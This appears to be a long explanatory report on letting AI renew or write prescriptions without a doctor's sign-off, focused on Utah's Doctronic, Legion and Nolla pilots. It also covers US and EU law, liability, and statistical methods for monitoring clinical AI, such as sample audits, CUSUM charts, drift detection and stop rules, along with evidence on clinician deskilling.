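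Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed only renewals that the AI completed, those 13 make up more than 2% of completed renewals. Even with 600 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.7%.

The company reports no adverse events, but this is weak evidence for autonomy because physicians could stop a bad renewal before the pharmacy received it. It would support removing the physicians only if their objections had been unnecessary, and the 13 safety flags suggest that some were needed.

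After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that physicians' disagreements with the AI carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied the risk ratings. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state, according to Nonalgorithmic.

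About seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. So Utah has been slower to remove physicians than the 250-patient rule might lead one to expect. The state has also made removing them conditional on "consistent safety" in phase one, which it hasn't defined.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the company plans to have physicians sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to review every decision for 1,000 patients. If physicians found no errors, the full review would put the error rate below about 0.3% by the rule of three, while a 10% sample would only put it below about 3%.

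The pilot may also be too small for its purpose. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. At that rate, collecting the 3,000 error-free cases needed for the blood pressure threshold would take almost four years, but the agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Volume might grow quickly if physicians stepped back, but the AI would then be acting alone while the evidence was still being collected.

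### What the AI can't see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not the patient's blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the dangers this creates. A patient on an antidepressant may have since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. A hospital may have told a patient to stop taking a drug while the old prescription remained active.

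The AI asks patients about such changes, but they may forget or not know. Four researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

The office considered requiring either access to the patient's full medical record or a free video visit, encouraging patients to accept one of these, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It recommended encouraging patients and having Doctronic record why any patient declined.

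The argument for not requiring a full record was that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too. Doctors approve refill requests from a queue, sometimes without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. Requiring a full record would also shut out some people who have trouble getting care. One estimate is that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

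This is a relative standard, so the choice of comparison matters. The pharmacist is a poor comparison, because an emergency refill is a stopgap, usually for 30 days, whereas the AI can renew for 90. The office acknowledges that pharmacists may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. A hurried doctor is a better comparison, but nobody has measured how often such doctors approve a renewal they shouldn't, so the state can't tell whether the AI does better or worse.

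The benefits are just as uncertain. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Only some of them stopped because renewing was difficult, and only some of those would have used an AI. In its status report, the office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

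The office also recommended changes to individual drugs:

- **Flecainide**, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, should come off the list.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which all raise the risk of bleeding, should require questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before every refill. Any "yes" should send the request to a physician, and current blood tests should be on file.
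- **Prednisone and similar steroids** should never get an automatic renewal for a short course, and long-term users should see a physician regularly.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

Unlike the 250-patient count, these rules are different for a blood thinner than for a vitamin. They also weaken the office's reason for not requiring medical records, which was that the list already excluded the drugs whose prescribing depends most on recent test results. If apixaban and chlorthalidone need current blood tests, the list still contained some of those drugs four months after the pilot began. The state's later slides report that one drug had been removed from the list and that requirements for medical records had improved.

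### Why did the medical board want to suspend the pilot?

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

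The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, made the same argument in an interview that Nonalgorithmic quotes: "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now."

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They also said that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

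The state's reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension. As long as physicians approve every renewal in advance, the AI is an advisory tool, and suspending it would protect patients only from errors the physicians miss. But the board was mainly worried about the later phases, and the state didn't say how many errors would keep the AI from reaching them.

The board's position also has a gap, because if every refill needs a careful reassessment, many human doctors already fall short. That would be a reason to improve their renewals as well, or to find out whether an AI that asks eight sets of questions every time does better than a doctor who asks none.

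In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to the board to support strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Most prescribers in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues held the same position. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania called Utah's overall approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in the subtitle of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

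Fierce Healthcare reports that the state and the board have since formed a joint working group. The state has also asked the board to help assess four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. One would keep the AI under a physician's supervision, and another would require evidence from monitored clinical trials. A third would resemble a doctor's training, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluating the AI before it enters a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The last would focus on tracking harm and changes in performance throughout the AI's use.

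A clinical trial would fill the largest gap in the evidence so far. Utah could randomly assign willing patients to AI or ordinary renewals, then compare missed doses, hospital visits and harmful prescriptions. The current pilot has no comparison group, so even a thousand successful renewals wouldn't show whether patients were better off.

### A first prescription for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. The company describes the pilot as the first of its kind in the US. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

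| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews some psychiatric drugs | Writes first prescriptions for acne |
| Physician approves in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

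In Nolla's case, the physicians withdraw after fewer patients, even though the AI makes the harder decision. A renewal relies on a diagnosis a clinician has already made, while a first prescription requires the AI to recognize acne and choose a treatment.

Lower stakes can justify this, because most wrong acne creams cause irritation or don't work, and patients can see the result on their own skin. The illustrative threshold for renewing an acne cream was an error rate of about 1%. If Nolla's AI made no errors in 100 patients, its error rate would probably be below 3%, and if it made none in 500, the rate would probably be below 0.6%. It would therefore meet the threshold only during the second stage, after it had begun to act alone. For Doctronic's blood thinners, even the full 1,250 patients would be far too few.

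That comparison assumes that the physicians catch every error, including cases where the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne. It also leaves out rare but serious mistakes, such as giving a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. A short list of mild treatments helps with both problems because it limits the harm a wrong decision can do.

Utah approved Nolla while the review of Doctronic's data was still going on. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October expansion also included physical therapy after childbirth. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and policy who advises Utah, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns that regulators who accept one use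 of AI can soon find themselves accepting far more than they had planned.

### What US federal law requires

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so its agreement with Doctronic leaves the company subject to all federal laws. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the AP whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

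The FDA regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. Since 2016 the law has exempted some clinical decision support, but only if it makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, says that for such a review the developer should tell the clinician what the software is for, which patient data it uses, and what evidence supports it. The developer should also explain the software's logic in plain language, and the clinician should be able to see when important data are missing. The revision relaxed an earlier restriction, so software can now offer a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

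This rule separates advice from autonomous action in roughly the right place, since software that sends a prescription without a clinician can't meet it. Doctronic might argue that its AI was only advising a physician in phase one, but that argument would fail in phase two, when a physician sees the renewal only after the pharmacy has received it.

The rule is weak because it requires only that clinicians be able to review the tool's advice. People can open the relevant information and still miss the danger, as happened in the prescribing experiment, so an advisory tool can meet the FDA's condition even if clinicians rarely catch its mistakes.

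The FDA has sometimes demanded much stronger evidence than Utah has for software that acts alone. IDx-DR, the eye-disease system, had to beat fixed accuracy targets in a trial that compared its results with an independent diagnosis, even though it could only refer patients to a specialist. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for a blood thinner, but its agreement with Utah sets no such target and includes no independent standard for judging its decisions.

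The FDA is also experimenting with looser rules. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions. The pilot doesn't change who may prescribe, but selected manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorization before sale, while they collect data on how their devices perform in use. As in Utah, some of the evidence comes after patients have started using the product.

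A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let an AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state has authorized it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill has no accuracy requirement of its own, so the standard would depend on the FDA and each state. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025 and will lapse if it hasn't become law by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

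Requiring both approvals would still be stricter than the present arrangement, in which Utah has acted and the FDA has not intervened. A state medical agency knows its local clinics but is unlikely to have the FDA's experience in judging trials.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes most medical AI that needs an independent safety assessment. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, recognize automation bias, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

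The duty doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A hospital could let an AI renew prescriptions alone if trained staff could monitor it and step in, so the Act could allow something like Utah's third phase. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need approval under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, those laws still require manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended.

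### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

When a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from an advisory tool, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice and may also have a claim against the developer or the hospital. Once the AI acts alone, there may be no doctor who made the decision.

Utah's agreement preserves the right of harmed patients to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against state agencies that arise from the pilot. The state promised not to take disciplinary action against the company for unlicensed practice while it follows the agreement, or against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled.

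Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200. In its May memorandum, the state called for removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

Such a cap would also give the company less reason to prevent rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes $500,000 in harm. Full liability would cost Doctronic an average of $50 per renewal, far more than its fee, so it would have to make the AI safer or drop the riskiest drugs. A $200 cap would reduce that average cost to two cents per renewal.

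The state's slides list updates to the terms among the pilot's improvements. But according to Nonalgorithmic, the JAMA Internal Medicine article published at the end of August still described terms that capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied a physician–patient relationship. The agreement also exempts the company from the usual telehealth duty to give patients their medical records. The AI logs its decisions, but a patient who can't get those logs may struggle to prove what went wrong.

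Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello told Stanford Law School that courts haven't worked out who is responsible for an AI's errors, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Legion's patients also keep their legal remedies, and Nolla's would too if its agreement follows the same pattern. None of these three arrangements is obviously as clear as the one for IDx-DR, whose manufacturer accepts liability by contract for its diagnoses.

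New EU product liability rules will give patients a more direct route to compensation from an AI's manufacturer. The rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Patients won't have to prove negligence, but they will generally still have to show that the AI was defective and that the defect caused their harm. A wrong decision isn't automatically a defect, since even a very good AI will sometimes make one. Courts will have to decide how reliable patients are entitled to expect an AI to be.

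## How can errors be found once no clinician reviews each decision?

When clinicians must approve an AI's decisions, each disagreement is recorded as an override. The override rate is a poor measure of accuracy, but a sudden change in it is a useful warning. If doctors who normally reject 3% of an AI's renewals start rejecting 8%, somebody will ask why. Once the AI acts alone, this warning disappears because there are no overrides to count. Proposals for monitoring medical AI still tend to rely on overrides. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* both list them among the signals that hospitals should watch.

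Missed cases become harder to find because a wrong renewal looks exactly like a right one in the AI's log. The hospital learns of the error only if the patient comes to harm or another clinician notices it, perhaps in a different hospital. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in radiology. UK law still requires a person to sign off each X-ray report. If AI reported normal X-rays without that sign-off, radiology departments would lose their usual audits of discrepancies between reports. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal.

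### Auditing a sample

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 0.5%, and clinicians audit a random 10% of them. The chance that all 100 audited decisions are correct is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the audit has only about a 39% chance of finding any of the month's five or so errors. Reaching a 95% chance would require auditing about 600 decisions, which would take six months at this rate. If the auditors recognize only 60% of the errors they review, the monthly chance falls to 26%.

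The hospital also can't tell whether the AI has got worse if it finds one error in 100 cases, because that result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

The number of cases audited matters far more than the percentage. A 10% audit of 100,000 decisions would review 10,000 cases and find about 50 errors. At the pace of Utah's pilot so far, auditing 5% to 10% of Doctronic's renewals would mean reviewing at most seven a month.

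Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on risky cases. For example, if the 100 riskiest decisions each month have a 3% error rate and the other 900 have a rate of about 0.2%, the riskiest 100 would contain about three of the month's roughly five expected errors.

| Decisions audited each month | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 100 at random | 39% |
| The 100 riskiest | 95% |
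| 70 of the riskiest and 30 of the others | 89% |

The third option is probably the best. Its 30 other cases give the audit some chance of finding errors that the AI makes with confidence, which an audit of only the riskiest decisions would never find. But the mixed sample measures the overall error rate poorly. Each of those 30 cases represents 30 decisions, so one error among them would add 30 errors to the month's estimate.

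The sample should also include requests that the AI refused, since a wrong refusal can leave a patient without a drug. Auditors should decide each case before seeing the AI's decision, to limit automation bias. A hospital can measure how many errors its auditors catch by adding known errors to their queue, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

Another AI could check every decision, rather than only a sample. Basile Njei of Yale recommends independent "verifier agents" to do this in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026). Clinicians could then audit cases where the two systems disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

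### Hospital visits, blood tests and complaints

A hospital can also link the AI's decisions to what happens to patients afterwards. This costs little per case, but most bad outcomes have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose 2% of patients have an unplanned hospital visit within a month of any renewal, and one AI error in 20 causes an extra visit. At an error rate of 0.5%, the AI's mistakes would raise the share from 2% to 2.025%. Detecting that increase reliably would take nearly two million decisions, even if the hospital knew the 2% exactly.

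Errors are easier to find by tracking narrow outcomes than broad ones. For example, serious bleeds among patients on a blood thinner are much rarer than hospital visits in general, and the drug is more likely to have caused them. A blood test may show that a drug is harming a patient's kidneys before the patient feels ill. But patients who never have the test, or who go to a hospital with separate records, will be missing from the data.

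Some outcomes also take so long to arrive that a service waiting for them could use a failing AI for years. To count the cancers that Google's mammography AI had missed, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months, because British women are screened every three years.

The AI's decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. If it withholds a drug, nobody learns how the patient would have done on it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) discusses this difficulty.

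Pharmacists and patients can report problems within hours, including kinds of error that nobody had thought to measure. Pharmacists may spot a dangerous combination before they hand over the drug, though they don't see prescriptions that the AI refused. Patients notice a rash but not a missing blood test. The main weakness is that few people report anything, which is why Nash and colleagues consider reports of harm insufficient. If people reported one error in 20, an AI with a 0.5% error rate would generate one report for every 4,000 decisions.

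### A running score for errors

Hospitals that review results once a year can take months to notice that an AI has got worse. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn of the same delay when hospitals pool surgeons' results over time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids the wait by updating a score after every case and raising an alarm when the score crosses a limit.

The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate, p₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, p₁. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgery, gives the rule for updating the score:

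new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + w)

w = ln(p₁/p₀) after an error

w = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a correct decision

With p₀ at 0.5% and p₁ at 1%, each error adds about 0.69 to the score and each correct decision subtracts about 0.005. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good decisions can't hide a later decline. Here is a run of audited cases with the limit set at 1.4:

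| Audited cases | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 59 | All correct | 0 |
| 60 | Error | 0.69 |
| 61 to 149 | All correct | 0.24 |
| 150 | Error | 0.94 |
| 151 to 189 | All correct | 0.74 |
| 190 | Error | 1.43, which sets off the alarm |

The alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the AI has got worse, because an AI that still errs in 0.5% of cases has about a 7% chance of making at least three errors in 190 cases.

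The limit is a compromise between false alarms and delay. With a limit of 1.4, an AI whose error rate hadn't changed would set off a false alarm about once in 1,700 audited cases, on average. If the error rate doubled to 1%, the alarm would come after about 450 cases. At 100 audits a month, there would be a false alarm about every 17 months, and the doubling would go undetected for about four and a half months, during which the AI would make about 45 errors. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the alarm would come after about 60 cases, or less than three weeks. The chart therefore detects a sudden failure much faster than a gradual decline.

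In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) tried the method on a hospital's past records. They looked at low Apgar scores, a sign that a baby is in poor condition five minutes after birth. In 2005 the hospital had 27 such babies, ten more than expected from its earlier rate. Among first-time mothers, the chart would have raised alarms at the 755th and 1,387th births of the year, in time for staff to look for a cause.

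That is encouraging, but the same chart would raise a false alarm about once every 1,730 births. There were nearly 2,000 births to first-time mothers that year, so one of the two alarms could easily have been due to chance. The hospital also knew the outcome of every birth, whereas a prescribing service knows whether a decision was right only if somebody has checked it.

### When patients or equipment change

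An AI can get worse even if nobody alters it. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two causes. In dataset drift, the information the AI receives changes, for example because a laboratory buys new instruments. In concept drift, the same information comes to mean something different, such as when treatment guidelines change.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

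The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. But many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, and it may not have suited patients with a virus.

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. If the software had been starting treatment by itself, it would have treated about 410 more patients a day across the 24 hospitals, and nurses would not have received the alerts that revealed the problem.

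Drift was easier to measure in Google's mammography AI, whose cut-off researchers had set using scans from 2016. When they ran it silently at two London screening services in 2023, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and raised the cut-off, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

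They could act so quickly because they tracked how many women the AI called back, which they knew immediately, instead of waiting to learn who had cancer. Comparing the AI's rate with the human readers' rates also showed that differences in the women screened could not explain most of the increase. A service with no human readers would lack that comparison. Smaller changes would be harder to spot because the rates varied a lot from week to week.

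Feng and colleagues recommend similar charts for the information going into an AI, since these don't require knowing the right answer. A prescribing service could track patients' ages, the drugs they request and how often a record is incomplete. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that measuring performance alone is a poor way to detect changes in the input data, and that detection depends heavily on sample size. Auditors can use unusual inputs to decide what to check, though such inputs don't necessarily mean the AI is making more errors.

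### What should a software update trigger?

Besides re-running stored cases, a hospital can test a new version on cases with known answers that the developer has never seen. Britain's breast screening programme has such a test for its human readers. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a 2025 study by Taib and colleagues that gave 600 cases from that test to two versions of a commercial AI. The area under the curve was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The test takes far less time than waiting for cancers to appear, but it can't show how the update will work with a particular hospital's equipment and patients.

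If the new version passes, the hospital should run it silently beside the old one before switching over. The hospital should reset the CUSUM score to zero when the new version takes over. Auditors should check a larger sample for the first few months.

Updates to other equipment need the same attention. At one Scottish screening service, the share of women an AI would have called back roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography machines' own software. A prescribing AI could be just as sensitive to a new laboratory system or a change in how pharmacies record doses. Hospitals need a list of every system that sends data to the AI, and notice before any of them changes.

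When an AI keeps modifying itself, it is unclear when to test it again. Managed Healthcare Executive notes that an agent the FDA approves in January might work quite differently by July. The simplest solution is to let an AI act alone only if it stays fixed between announced updates. A fixed AI's performance can still drift, but the hospital knows which version its evidence applies to.

### How well do hospitals monitor AI now?

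Hospitals' monitoring of AI has not kept up with their use of it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Hospitals that reported any specific use averaged more than nine uses, and 41% of all hospitals used AI to recommend treatments.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analyzed what hospitals said about checking their models. In 2024, 70.7% evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them, up from 62.6% a year earlier, and 56.9% checked for bias. Only 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use. Nearly 17% were unsure who had developed their models, which would make it hard to learn of updates. These answers usually came from hospitals' chief information officers and don't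 show how thorough the checks were.

Interviews suggest that many checks on healthcare AI are basic. Most of the institutions studied in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* improvised their monitoring. One medical informatics chief recalled that "five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything" and that the hospital then settled on a yearly check.

Radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* often compared the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand. Ten participants did no monitoring, mostly because their AI projects were still at an early stage. Manual comparison is sensible for an advisory tool, but it becomes impossible once radiologists stop writing the reports.

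Few studies have tested monitoring systems in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that the best evidence came from a handful of studies, mostly in rich countries and technically advanced departments such as radiology. In a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies asked hospitals to reconsider at least once a year whether each AI needs a new performance check, but called for robust continuous monitoring before any AI works autonomously. Judging by the surveys and interviews, many hospitals couldn't yet monitor AI that way.

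### Giving decisions back to clinicians

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends naming a person responsible for each AI and writing "stop rules" for when to switch it off. The hospital should set these rules before the AI starts to act, because a company losing money on a paused service has a strong reason to dismiss an alarm.

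Not every problem requires a complete stop. These illustrative rules for a prescribing AI match the response to the problem:

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The AI's decision may have caused a death or serious injury | Clinicians approve every request for that drug, starting the same day |
| The CUSUM chart raises an alarm | Clinicians approve all decisions in advance while staff look for the cause |
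| The share of requests that the AI approves changes suddenly | Auditors check twice as many cases |
| Audits fall two weeks behind | The service accepts fewer requests |

After an alarm, staff should first check that the data are correct, as Sibanda and Sibanda advise, because a recording error can look like a rise in mistakes.

Restoring clinician review of every decision takes far more staff time than auditing a sample. For a service that makes 1,000 decisions a month, at five minutes a case, auditing 100 takes about eight hours and reviewing all of them takes about 83. A service that makes 100,000 decisions a month would need about 50 full-time clinicians to review them all. If it doesn't have them, rushed reviewers will approve nearly everything and the service will appear safer than it is. It would do better to send patients back to their usual clinics, provided those clinics still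 have room.

The University of Michigan could easily pause its sepsis alerts because doctors and nurses were still looking after the same patients. A hospital that had let software take over that work and reduced its staff to match would have nobody to take over the work again if it paused the software.

### Do clinicians lose the skill?

Clinicians who take over again may also be out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

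*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI routinely. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

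The researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop. The patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors used the AI for those they thought most likely to have adenomas. Seasonal changes could also matter, since each period lasted only three months.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

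| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

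The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss in performance may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be less reassuring for a hospital that needs careful reviewers the day after an alarm than for one that can wait for its doctors to recover.

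All of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies. Clinicians who hand over a task completely could lose more skill, but neither study tested that. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will become less sure of what a normal one looks like, and that trainees may never learn. They propose mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' work. A random audit would already do this if the hospital divided the audited cases among all the clinicians who might have to take over, instead of leaving them to a small team.
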